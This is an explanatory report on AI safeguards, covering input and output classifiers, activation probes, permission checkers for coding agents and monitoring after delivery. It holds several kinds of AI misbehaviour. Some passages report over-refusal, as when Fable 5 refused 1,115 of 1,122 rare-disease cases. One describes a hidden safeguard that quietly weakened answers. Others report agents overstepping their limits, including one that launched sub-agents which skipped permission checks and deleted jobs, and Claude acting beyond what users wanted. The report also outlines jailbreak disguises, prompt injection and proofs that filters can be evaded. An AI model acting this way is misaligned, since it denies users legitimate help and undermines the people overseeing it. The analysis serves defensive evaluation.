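By contrast, Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt ordinary medical and educational questions, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Biology-related diversions fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "generally" still catch harmful and dual-use research (work with both helpful and harmful applications). "Generally" is less precise than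 a recall figure, so we can't determine from the 85% drop alone how much protection the company gave up, if any.

The next version, Fable 5.1, brought a similar cut in cybersecurity interventions. Anthropic says in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users of its coding tool will see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in software, though it still may not write code to exploit them. The classifier can therefore fire less often without being any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

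These figures also don't give the share of harmless requests that Anthropic diverts by mistake. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure counts correct flags along with wrong ones. The average also hides differences between users, since a biologist might trigger the safeguards all day and a novelist might never do so. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

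Anthropic also tried a hidden safeguard in Fable 5, which initially gave weaker help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Even so, a researcher who was wrongly flagged would get a worse answer and have no way of knowing it. Anthropic apologised within days and made the safeguard visible.

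As of Fable 5.2, flagged biology requests go to the newer Claude Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning have no fallback.

### How often guards stop harmless requests

Outside tests of Fable 5 found much higher refusal rates in some subjects than the average for all sessions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) tested the model on RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, so its score measured the safeguards rather than its medical ability.

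None of the refused requests in that study reached Opus 4.8. The study treats this as a conflict with Anthropic's documentation, but it probably happened because customers who call the model from their own software must set up the fallback themselves, as the help page explains. Input screening wasn't responsible for every refusal. On another medical test, 39 of the 305 refused answers already contained substantial clinical reasoning, so something stopped them after the model had started writing. Both results come from July, before Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier.

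Screening can also cause refusals on subjects with no obvious connection to danger. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) tested models on harmless reasoning puzzles and estimated that the safety layer reduced Fable 5's performance by about 16%. Having Opus 4.8 answer the refused puzzles recovered much of this loss, and the combined system scored just over 0.9 out of 1, compared with 0.74 for Opus 4.8 alone. Opus 5, which has its own classifier, refused all 27 puzzles in a pilot, so it could not be scored.

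*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports that its guard wrongly flagged 0.08% of the questions in five ordinary collections, including school mathematics and programming exercises.

So a false positive rate means little without a description of the harmless prompts used to measure it. The pharmacy's customers will ask about overdoses, addictive drugs and poisons every day, usually for good reasons. A guard that rarely blocks a mathematics student's questions could still block too many of theirs to be useful, so the pharmacy should test it on its own customers' questions before letting it block anything.

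### What a prompt can and can't reveal

Screening the input has two advantages over waiting to screen the output. If the guard blocks a harmful request before the main model starts, the model never writes a harmful answer that a later fault could let through. Blocking early also saves the operator the computing needed for an answer, though it doesn't always save the customer money. Anthropic charges for some early refusals, including those by its biology classifier, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

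The main weakness is that the guard has to judge a request without knowing how the model will answer. A model might respond to an alarming question with sound safety advice, or give a dangerous answer to a harmless-looking one. The Qwen team suspects that this is why labels differ more across public test sets for prompts than for responses. Some test sets label borderline prompts safe on the assumption that the model will answer safely, while others label the same kind of prompt unsafe even if the answer would have been harmless. Classifiers that read the prompt and answer together avoid this guesswork but have to wait for at least part of the answer.

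Producing trial answers first can reduce the guesswork in screening prompts. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) has draft models respond to the prompt and combines the evidence from several responses before the main model runs. The method handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly, the same as the more conventional LlamaGuard. However, the drafts take extra computing, and a draft model may refuse where the main model would comply, or lack the knowledge that makes the main model's answer dangerous.

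Trial answers don't help when the user's purpose becomes clear only later, as with the question about password resets. In Anthropic's example from biology, scientists developed captopril, a blood-pressure medicine, by isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A guard that checks the whole conversation has more evidence, but it still can't find evidence the user hasn't supplied yet.

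### A mathematical limit on filtering

Better classifiers may never fully remove these weaknesses. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no efficient external filter can catch every harmful prompt. They assume a powerful, untrusted model and a filter that must let innocent prompts through. The filter's builders can prompt the model and study its answers, but the filter lacks full access to the model's internals and must run much faster than the model.

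The main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from the 1990s. Someone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a long series of steps that even many computers working together can't shorten much. If a puzzle takes time *t* to solve, the proof chooses *t* so that:

filter's running time < *t* ≤ model's running time

A model can read a harmful instruction hidden in a time-lock puzzle by solving the puzzle, but a filter that runs too quickly to solve it cannot. The proof constructs a model that solves the puzzle and obeys the instruction, along with prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish from innocent ones. It assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, which nobody has proved.

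Two further results cover slower filters, as long as they run in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. In both, the model cooperates with the attacker. In the first, they share a secret key, and the proof relies only on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the second, the attacker uses a public key that the filter also has, and the proof relies on public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages.

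Checking the output doesn't remove the problem. Ball and colleagues show that, for any model, there could be another whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. These outputs are harmful by a standard that neither the filter nor the model can consult. As a more practical example, they imagine a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. They accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. They also show that the limit on input filters applies to those that rewrite a prompt instead of blocking it, given a sufficiently robust way of watermarking text.

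The theorems prove that certain models exist, not that every model behaves this way, so they don't show that practical filters are useless. Ball and colleagues admit that the models they construct are contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have turned into real attacks before, citing the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. That is a good reason not to trust a filter completely, but we can't infer from it how often a filter will fail against a system's actual users. A filter that stops nine in ten harmful prompts is consistent with the theorems and may still prevent a great deal of harm.

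The limit also applies to filters outside the model. SingProbe's guard scores prompts and responses using the model's own internal workings, so the proofs don't directly rule it out. A developer could also pay for a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then keep the untrusted model, and how they would make sure the filter was trustworthy. These are fair questions, but a filter that can only return a label has fewer ways to cause harm than a model that writes answers and uses tools.

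Anthropic does not expect its classifiers to be perfect. It thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Its stated aim is to make these jailbreaks require enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

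## Checking outputs before they reach the user

An output filter checks what the model has written, so it doesn't have to predict the answer from the prompt. This adds delay because the software has to hold text back during the check. The designer decides how much to hold at a time.

### Holding a reply or streaming it

Suppose the online pharmacy's assistant writes a reply of 160 tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time) at 40 tokens a second. If the software checks the whole reply before displaying it, the customer waits about four seconds but never sees a reply that the filter flagged. If the software instead displays each word as the model writes it and checks the reply at the end, the customer can start reading immediately, but a harmful reply will be on the screen before the filter flags it. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes this trade-off, and *Predict,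 Don't React* (2026) reports that most guardrails in use still need the complete text.

The software can also release the reply in pieces and check each piece first. The wait before the first words appear is then:

wait = tokens held ÷ tokens per second + time for one check

If a model generates 40 tokens per second and a check takes 36 milliseconds, holding a 160-token reply until it is complete and checked makes the customer wait 160 ÷ 40 + 0.036 ≈ 4.04 seconds to see any text. Holding and checking ten tokens at a time cuts that wait to about 0.29 seconds.

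*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a filter that checks a reply sentence by sentence, with 16 checks of 36 milliseconds each. If the model stopped writing during each check, the checks would add 576 milliseconds in total. The filter checks one sentence while the model writes the next, so only the last check adds a delay, of 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes faster than the filter can check, and the added delay rises to about 103 milliseconds. Amazon's Bedrock service holds each chunk for checking by default (AWS, *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*), as Microsoft's does.

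Checking a reply in pieces still exposes the user to any text released before the flag. SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences, but this measure counts from the start of the reply rather than from where the harm begins, so a filter can score well by stopping the reply too soon. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked where the harmful content started in 300 replies. Two guards that score every token, including a streaming version of Qwen3Guard, tended to stop the reply before that point.

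A streaming guard, which checks a reply as it is generated, can mistakenly stop a reply that would have been harmless. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes both false alarms and missed cases to the guard's lack of access to the text still to come. For example, an answer about a drug overdose may open with alarming facts and then tell the reader to call an ambulance.

Repeated checks also give the filter more chances to flag a harmless reply by mistake. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of a false flag, 16 checks would wrongly stop 1 − 0.995¹⁶ ≈ 7.7% of harmless replies. The real increase is usually smaller because successive checks read much of the same text, so their errors aren't independent. Even so, SentGuard wrongly flagged an average of 7.41% of safe replies at some point across five test sets, and 15.2% on one of them.

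For the pharmacy's short answers about doses, holding the whole reply until it has been checked is probably worth the four-second delay. For a report that takes minutes to write, checking in pieces makes more sense. Anthropic's biology classifiers for Fable 5 check the model's replies as well as users' questions, which may explain why some of its refused medical answers broke off partway.

### Reading the prompt and the reply together

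The best-documented output filter is the one Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built for Anthropic's Claude models (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). It is meant only to stop people from using jailbreaks to get detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's first system for blocking jailbreaks, which it later replaced, used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Anthropic trained both on examples that language models wrote from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute use by 23.7% and refused an additional 0.38% of harmless queries.

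Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Some attackers scattered a request across harmless-looking material, so the input classifier didn't flag it. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by giving dangerous chemicals harmless-sounding names. The output classifier didn't have access to the prompt that set up the disguise, so it classified the answer as harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues trained a single "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt, then reads the reply alongside it in batches as the model writes. A code word that seems innocent in the reply is much easier to recognise next to the instruction that defined it. A request scattered across the prompt also tends to become recognisable once the model starts reassembling it in the reply.

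Disguises of this kind make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Two of the attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage to the answer.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the earlier pair, mainly because a larger model now had to read the outputs.

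### A cheap first stage

A cascade reduces this cost by running the expensive classifier only on what a cheap one flags. If the first stage costs *c₁* per exchange, the second costs *c₂*, and the first escalates a share *e* of traffic, then:

average cost = *c₁* + *e* × *c₂*

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage used about a third as much compute per input as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used on average 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounted for about 77% of that, so reducing its compute would save the most.

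The reported saving over the exchange classifier was larger, a factor of 5.4. But a newer second-stage classifier and better software alone produced a threefold saving, so the cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8.

Users don't notice the first stage's false positives, because the software sends those exchanges to the second stage instead of refusing them. Missing a harmful exchange is more serious, since the second stage never reads what the first has cleared. If the first stage flags 95% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade stops only about 90%. The developer should therefore set the first threshold low. Cunningham and colleagues chose one that flagged the vast majority of their recorded attacks.

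### A probe inside the model

To make the first stage cheaper still, Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe. As a model processes each token, every one of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a very small classifier that reads these numbers, which the model has to compute anyway. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

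*p*ₜ = σ(*W*ᵀψₜ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The sum inside the brackets is the token's raw score, *z*ₜ. A raw score of zero means a probability of 0.5.

For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

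A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless reply, so during training the probe uses a running average over the last 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

In use, the software replaces this with an exponential moving average, in which old scores gradually fade:

*m*ₜ = α*z*ₜ + (1 − α)*m*ₜ₋₁

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly they fade. This version stores only one number between tokens, while the running average needs the last 16 scores.

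Training raises another problem, because each label covers a whole exchange but the probe has to score every token. A harmful reply may begin with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that paragraph as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's error in proportion to e^(*z̄*ₜ/τ), where τ is a constant that they set to 1. Low-scoring tokens then count for very little, so training barely penalises the probe for giving the harmless paragraph low scores. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty. The probe stopped fewer attacks without either the averaging or the weighting, and fewest without both.

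On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers, the probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weighting for each combination using the same data they tested it on, which favours the combinations, although equal weights did nearly as well for this one.

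In the final system, the probe scores all traffic. When its score passes a threshold, the classifier reads the exchange too, and the software combines their raw scores:

*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier

For example, if the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of about 0.44. The classifier can therefore outweigh a false alarm from the probe, even though the probe has the larger weight.

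### Four systems compared

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each version of the system. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues measured compute relative to the earlier pair of classifiers, which they set at 100.

| System | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
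|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last refusal figure comes from a shadow-mode trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. In a million exchanges, that would be about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags.

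Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. In the paper it is a flag rate, so it includes any harmful queries that the system flagged correctly. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate still can't be much above 0.05%. The figure doesn't measure recall.

The announcement also describes the final system's refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the original refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the drop compared with that version is about a third. The two middle systems refused slightly less traffic than the final one.

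### How strong the evidence is

The reduction in computing is large and doesn't depend on rare events. The evidence that the final system is harder to break is much weaker, because it comes from 13 successful attacks against one system and one against another.

If we assume that successful attacks are independent and occur at a constant rate (a Poisson process), the 95% confidence interval is about 0.010 to 0.032 vulnerabilities per thousand queries for the first system and about 0.0001 to 0.028 for the final system. Most of each interval overlaps with the other.

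Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it helps to compare them directly. If both systems were equally easy to break, and 14 vulnerabilities fell at random among all the queries sent to either, the final system would have one or none about 15% of the time. The result therefore favours the final system but could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because queries aren't independent attempts when one attacker sends many variations on the same idea, and an attacker may send thousands.

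The conditions also changed. The systems guarded three different models, though Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, since earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid relatively more for attacks that worked on every question. It also gave participants the old questions and marking guides, and stopped charging them credits for queries. Free queries may lead people to send more queries per discovery, which would lower the measured rate even if the classifier were no better, while the guides could have raised it.

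Counting vulnerabilities also gives every successful attack the same weight. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

None of the paid attackers found a way to get full answers to all eight questions from the two-stage cascade. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. The same kind of programme's failure to find such an attack on the final system was therefore only modest evidence that none existed.

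Cunningham and colleagues found that some attacks during development succeeded because bugs in the surrounding software let harmful requests through, even without a weakness in a classifier. An auditor would call this a deficiency in operation. The paper recommends testing the system end to end.

### Probes at other companies

Google has also deployed probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds that screens prompts for help with cyberattacks. It clears prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. The cascade consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts and made fewer errors than Flash did alone, although the margin of error was wide.

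In the same work, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging scores can dilute the signal from a short harmful passage. Using the highest score instead helped. But none of the techniques significantly reduced the success of attackers who adapted to the defence, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's argument that probes are harder to fool than classifiers that read text.

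More recently, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small network as a probe on the activations of Beam, a model from their employer, Reflection AI. This probe also has a form of memory, a stored state that it updates at every token, so each score depends on the earlier conversation. They labelled chunks of each conversation separately so that the probe could learn to flag a harmful request and then let a refusal through.

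With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, the probe found 93.1% of harmful chunks, and Kimi K3, a general-purpose model given a written policy, found 72.7%. This comparison favours the probe because the same automated judge labelled its training data and the test data. Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false positive rates on single requests outside long conversations.

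Alfano and colleagues then replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. The probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but it missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested. Because the attacks were recorded, the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

Holding each token until its score arrived added a small delay. With 64 people using the system at once, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The probe takes little compute, but it still reduced total output, and giving it an extra processor almost eliminated that loss.

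### Checking an agent's actions

An agent's most important output is often a tool call, such as a command to delete a file. The software can't usefully release part of a call, so it has to hold the whole call until the check finishes.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for the user's approval before running most commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many stopped reading them carefully. In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, decides which actions to allow.

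Most actions never reach the classifier. The software automatically allows tools that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can reverse later. It sends everything else, including most system commands, to the classifier, which has two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same evidence before deciding.

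The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could argue that a dangerous command is safe. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, where an outsider might have planted instructions. But without those results, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. By contrast, the checker for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reads shortened tool results and can look things up without changing anything, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026).

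When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the software gives the agent the reason and lets it try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software prompts the user. A false positive therefore usually results in just one retry. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) uses a similar design, in which a person receives the full history once the agent has used all its retries.

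### Error rates for action checks

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5%. The second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite the project's history.

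*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later study that compared the classifier with people. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose database was at stake. But they also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 requests, and anyone's attention could decline in this way.

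OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, checks only actions that would leave Codex's sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed review and Auto-review denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Auto-review does not check for harmful actions inside the sandbox, and an agent that hides its purpose could make a harmful request look harmless.

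besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of a much less favourable test of auto mode. The test used 128 scenarios about tasks such as deleting old code branches and restarting services. The scenarios varied in how precisely the user specified the target, so many of the requests were ambiguous.

| Check | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Reported by |
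|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Real staff sessions | 17% | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured | Anthropic |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported | Anthropic |
| Claude Code auto mode | Operations tasks, many ambiguous | 81.0% | 19.8% | besthub.dev |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic cases of exceeding the user's request | 9.7% | 0.9% of actions that users had approved | Trębacz and colleagues |
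| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | Not measured separately | Trębacz and colleagues |

Results for the same product range from 5.7% to 81.0%, largely because of the choice of test. A command that sends passwords to a stranger is dangerous whatever the user said, but whether an agent may delete a particular branch depends on what the user meant, which may be unclear from a vague request.

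Going by the published percentages, 51 of the 115 actions missed in the operations test never reached the classifier, because earlier rules had already allowed them. A better classifier wouldn't have stopped any of those. Anthropic has updated the classifier since that test, and Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, found that one round of changes cut its miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%.

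Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. The same test is more informative about Auto-review, which reduced the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

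### Commands with hidden effects

Even a correct reading of a command may not reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two examples that auto mode allowed. In one, the user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, which also overwrote the project's source code. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables. Both commands were exactly what the user had requested, but the programs they started caused the damage.

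*Shall We Approve?* proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the checker a short report of what changed. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox added half a second for each command the checker allowed. This works for changes to files and databases that the software can copy. An email or a bank transfer would be harder to test this way.

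If an agent has only a few well-defined tools, fixed rules can give firmer protection than a classifier. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes rules written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. On a set of customer-service tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 changes that the rules prohibited. The guard stopped 1,702 calls, none of which took effect. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 70.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the guard blocked calls without explaining why, agents completed 68.9%.

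The rules are only as good as the policy behind them, and they need to describe what each tool does. LEANGUARD couldn't determine the effect of general system commands, so it blocked them. Blocking them would suit the pharmacy's assistant, which needs only a few tools, but would make a programming agent nearly useless.

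## Monitoring a system after its outputs are delivered

A filter that checks one reply or command at a time misses harm that becomes visible only across many of them, as with the lender's assistant. Monitoring after delivery can compare exchanges from different days, sessions and accounts.

Suppose 200 accounts at the online pharmacy ask how to renew a prescription for the same sedative, in nearly the same words, on the same afternoon. Each question is ordinary, and the assistant is right to answer it. Only their similarity suggests that one person controls all the accounts. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar problem with Claude's ability to operate a computer in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

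Monitoring can also reveal a gradual loss of quality that is hard to see in individual answers. If the share of wrong answers about delivery times rises from 2% to 4%, each wrong answer still looks like the ones the pharmacy has always had.

The log may also contain faults that nobody anticipated. Sumers and colleagues gave their monitor a list of harms but also told it to flag anything else that was clearly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't cover.

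### What the log must hold

An investigator can only work with what the organisation recorded. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), guidance from a US committee of accounting and auditing bodies, lists records to keep, including prompts, outputs, standing instructions, the model version, its settings and any plugins. Organisations that use agents also need to record the agents' actions.

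| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompt, with standing instructions and retrieved text | Whether the fault began with the user, a document or the company's own instructions |
| Output | What the user received, and how much of it if a filter cut in |
| Model and configuration version | Which other replies the same fault may have affected |
| Tool calls, their results and any approvals | What the agent changed, and who allowed it |
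| Safeguard verdicts and scores | Whether a safeguard missed the fault or never ran |
| Time, account and session | Which exchanges belong together |

The verdicts should also cover exchanges that no safeguard flagged. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether an unflagged exchange passed a check or was never checked.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifier for biological risks did not run on a system that collected feedback from contractors, according to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), a summary of the company's August 2026 risk report. The system handled 133 million conversations with about 50,000 people in that time. A setting meant for internal tests had turned off both blocking and the record of what the classifier would have flagged. Roughly 11 million conversations a month had no verdicts, so comparing the number of conversations with the number of verdicts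 would have exposed the fault.

Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could scan them with a later model, Claude Sonnet 5. Staff then read 62 conversations flagged as high-risk, excluding those from authorised attack tests, and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. This is reassuring, but the scan could also have missed cases. If the scan had found real help with a weapon, the discovery might have come almost a year late.

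Some AI use at Anthropic was neither logged nor monitored. ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on the same risk report, describes one such case, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with an option that skips permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff learned about the agents only from the deletion.

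Many agents may keep poor records. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose an inventory of what an agent can access, change and remember, and what evidence it leaves. They filled it in for 13 open-source agents and scored how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident. The score covers logging, protection against tampering, how long logs are kept, control over changes to prompts, and records of where tools and other components came from. Of the three types of agent tested, coding agents had the highest average, at 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer from retrieved documents had the lowest, at 21.0.

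Dutta and Moharir relied on the agents' documentation, so a low score may mean only that the documentation doesn't describe the logging. A company can also add its own logging when it deploys an open-source agent. With 13 agents split among three types, a different sample could easily change the averages. The scores are more useful as a reason for buyers to ask about logs than as a measure of what deployed agents record.

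The inventory can also help a company notice when someone weakens the logging. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the agents' inventories, such as turning off logs or adding tools, and software that compared versions identified all of them. But the software can detect only changes that appear in the inventory, so it would probably have missed the fault in Anthropic's contractor system, where turning off one function had an unintended effect on another.

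### The privacy cost

A log detailed enough for investigating faults also contains sensitive information. A pharmacy's log, for example, would link customers to their illnesses, and an employee or a thief could misuse it. The pharmacy can replace names with codes, store the key to those codes separately, restrict access and delete old records, but each of these steps makes monitoring harder. If the pharmacy deletes its logs after 30 days and discovers a fault after 60, it can't trace the first customers affected.

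People whose data appears in an AI company's logs may not know the company has it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Anthropic's model, Claude. Some of these requests, which the customers had not chosen to share with Anthropic, contained working passwords and other credentials, including those for a Russian government database.

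Some business customers have agreements under which an AI provider keeps none of their conversations. This protects confidential work, but it also removes the evidence used for monitoring after delivery. In one of Anthropic's cases, a platform serving virologists in countries where Claude is unavailable used such a service to hide its content. Anthropic concluded that it must retain some data to offer its most capable biology models safely. How long it should keep the data and who should be able to read it remain open questions.

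### Finding a single odd case

Operators monitor delivered outputs for three kinds of anomaly: a single odd case, a suspicious pattern of ordinary cases, and drift in the system's behavior. Each kind requires a different method, because a conversation can be ordinary by itself but part of a suspicious group, and a system can drift without producing one strange reply.

To find an odd conversation, software can convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then measures the distance from a new conversation to, say, the ten most similar ones in the baseline:

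oddness = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₁₀) / 10

The pharmacy would send the conversations with the highest scores to a person for review. The score measures how unusual a conversation is, not how harmful it is. A request for software that scans hospital networks would score high because it is far from the usual questions about tablets and deliveries, but so would a request for a poem about a cat. An attacker who phrases a request like an ordinary customer will get a low score.

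Sampling makes single cases much harder to find. If monitoring examines a random share *s* of the traffic, and *n* harmful exchanges occur, the chance that it examines at least one is:

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk all occurred where monitoring sampled 0.2% of activity. If the sampling is random and each incident is one exchange, there is a 0.2% chance of examining a given incident and an 18% chance of examining at least one of 100. Sampling can be enough to measure how often a common fault occurs, but it is poorly suited to finding rare disasters.

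### Grouping ordinary conversations

Software can find suspicious patterns by grouping similar conversations and then looking for something unusual about a group, such as many new accounts using the same wording. Anthropic does this with a system called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in detail.

A language model first extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic. Clio converts these descriptions into embeddings and groups them with k-means, a standard method that starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats. This reduces the total squared distance between the conversations and their centres:

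total = Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎‖²

Here *x*ᵢ is the embedding of conversation *i*, and μ₍ᵢ₎ is the centre of its group. Another model reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary for it. Clio then arranges the groups into broader categories that staff can browse.

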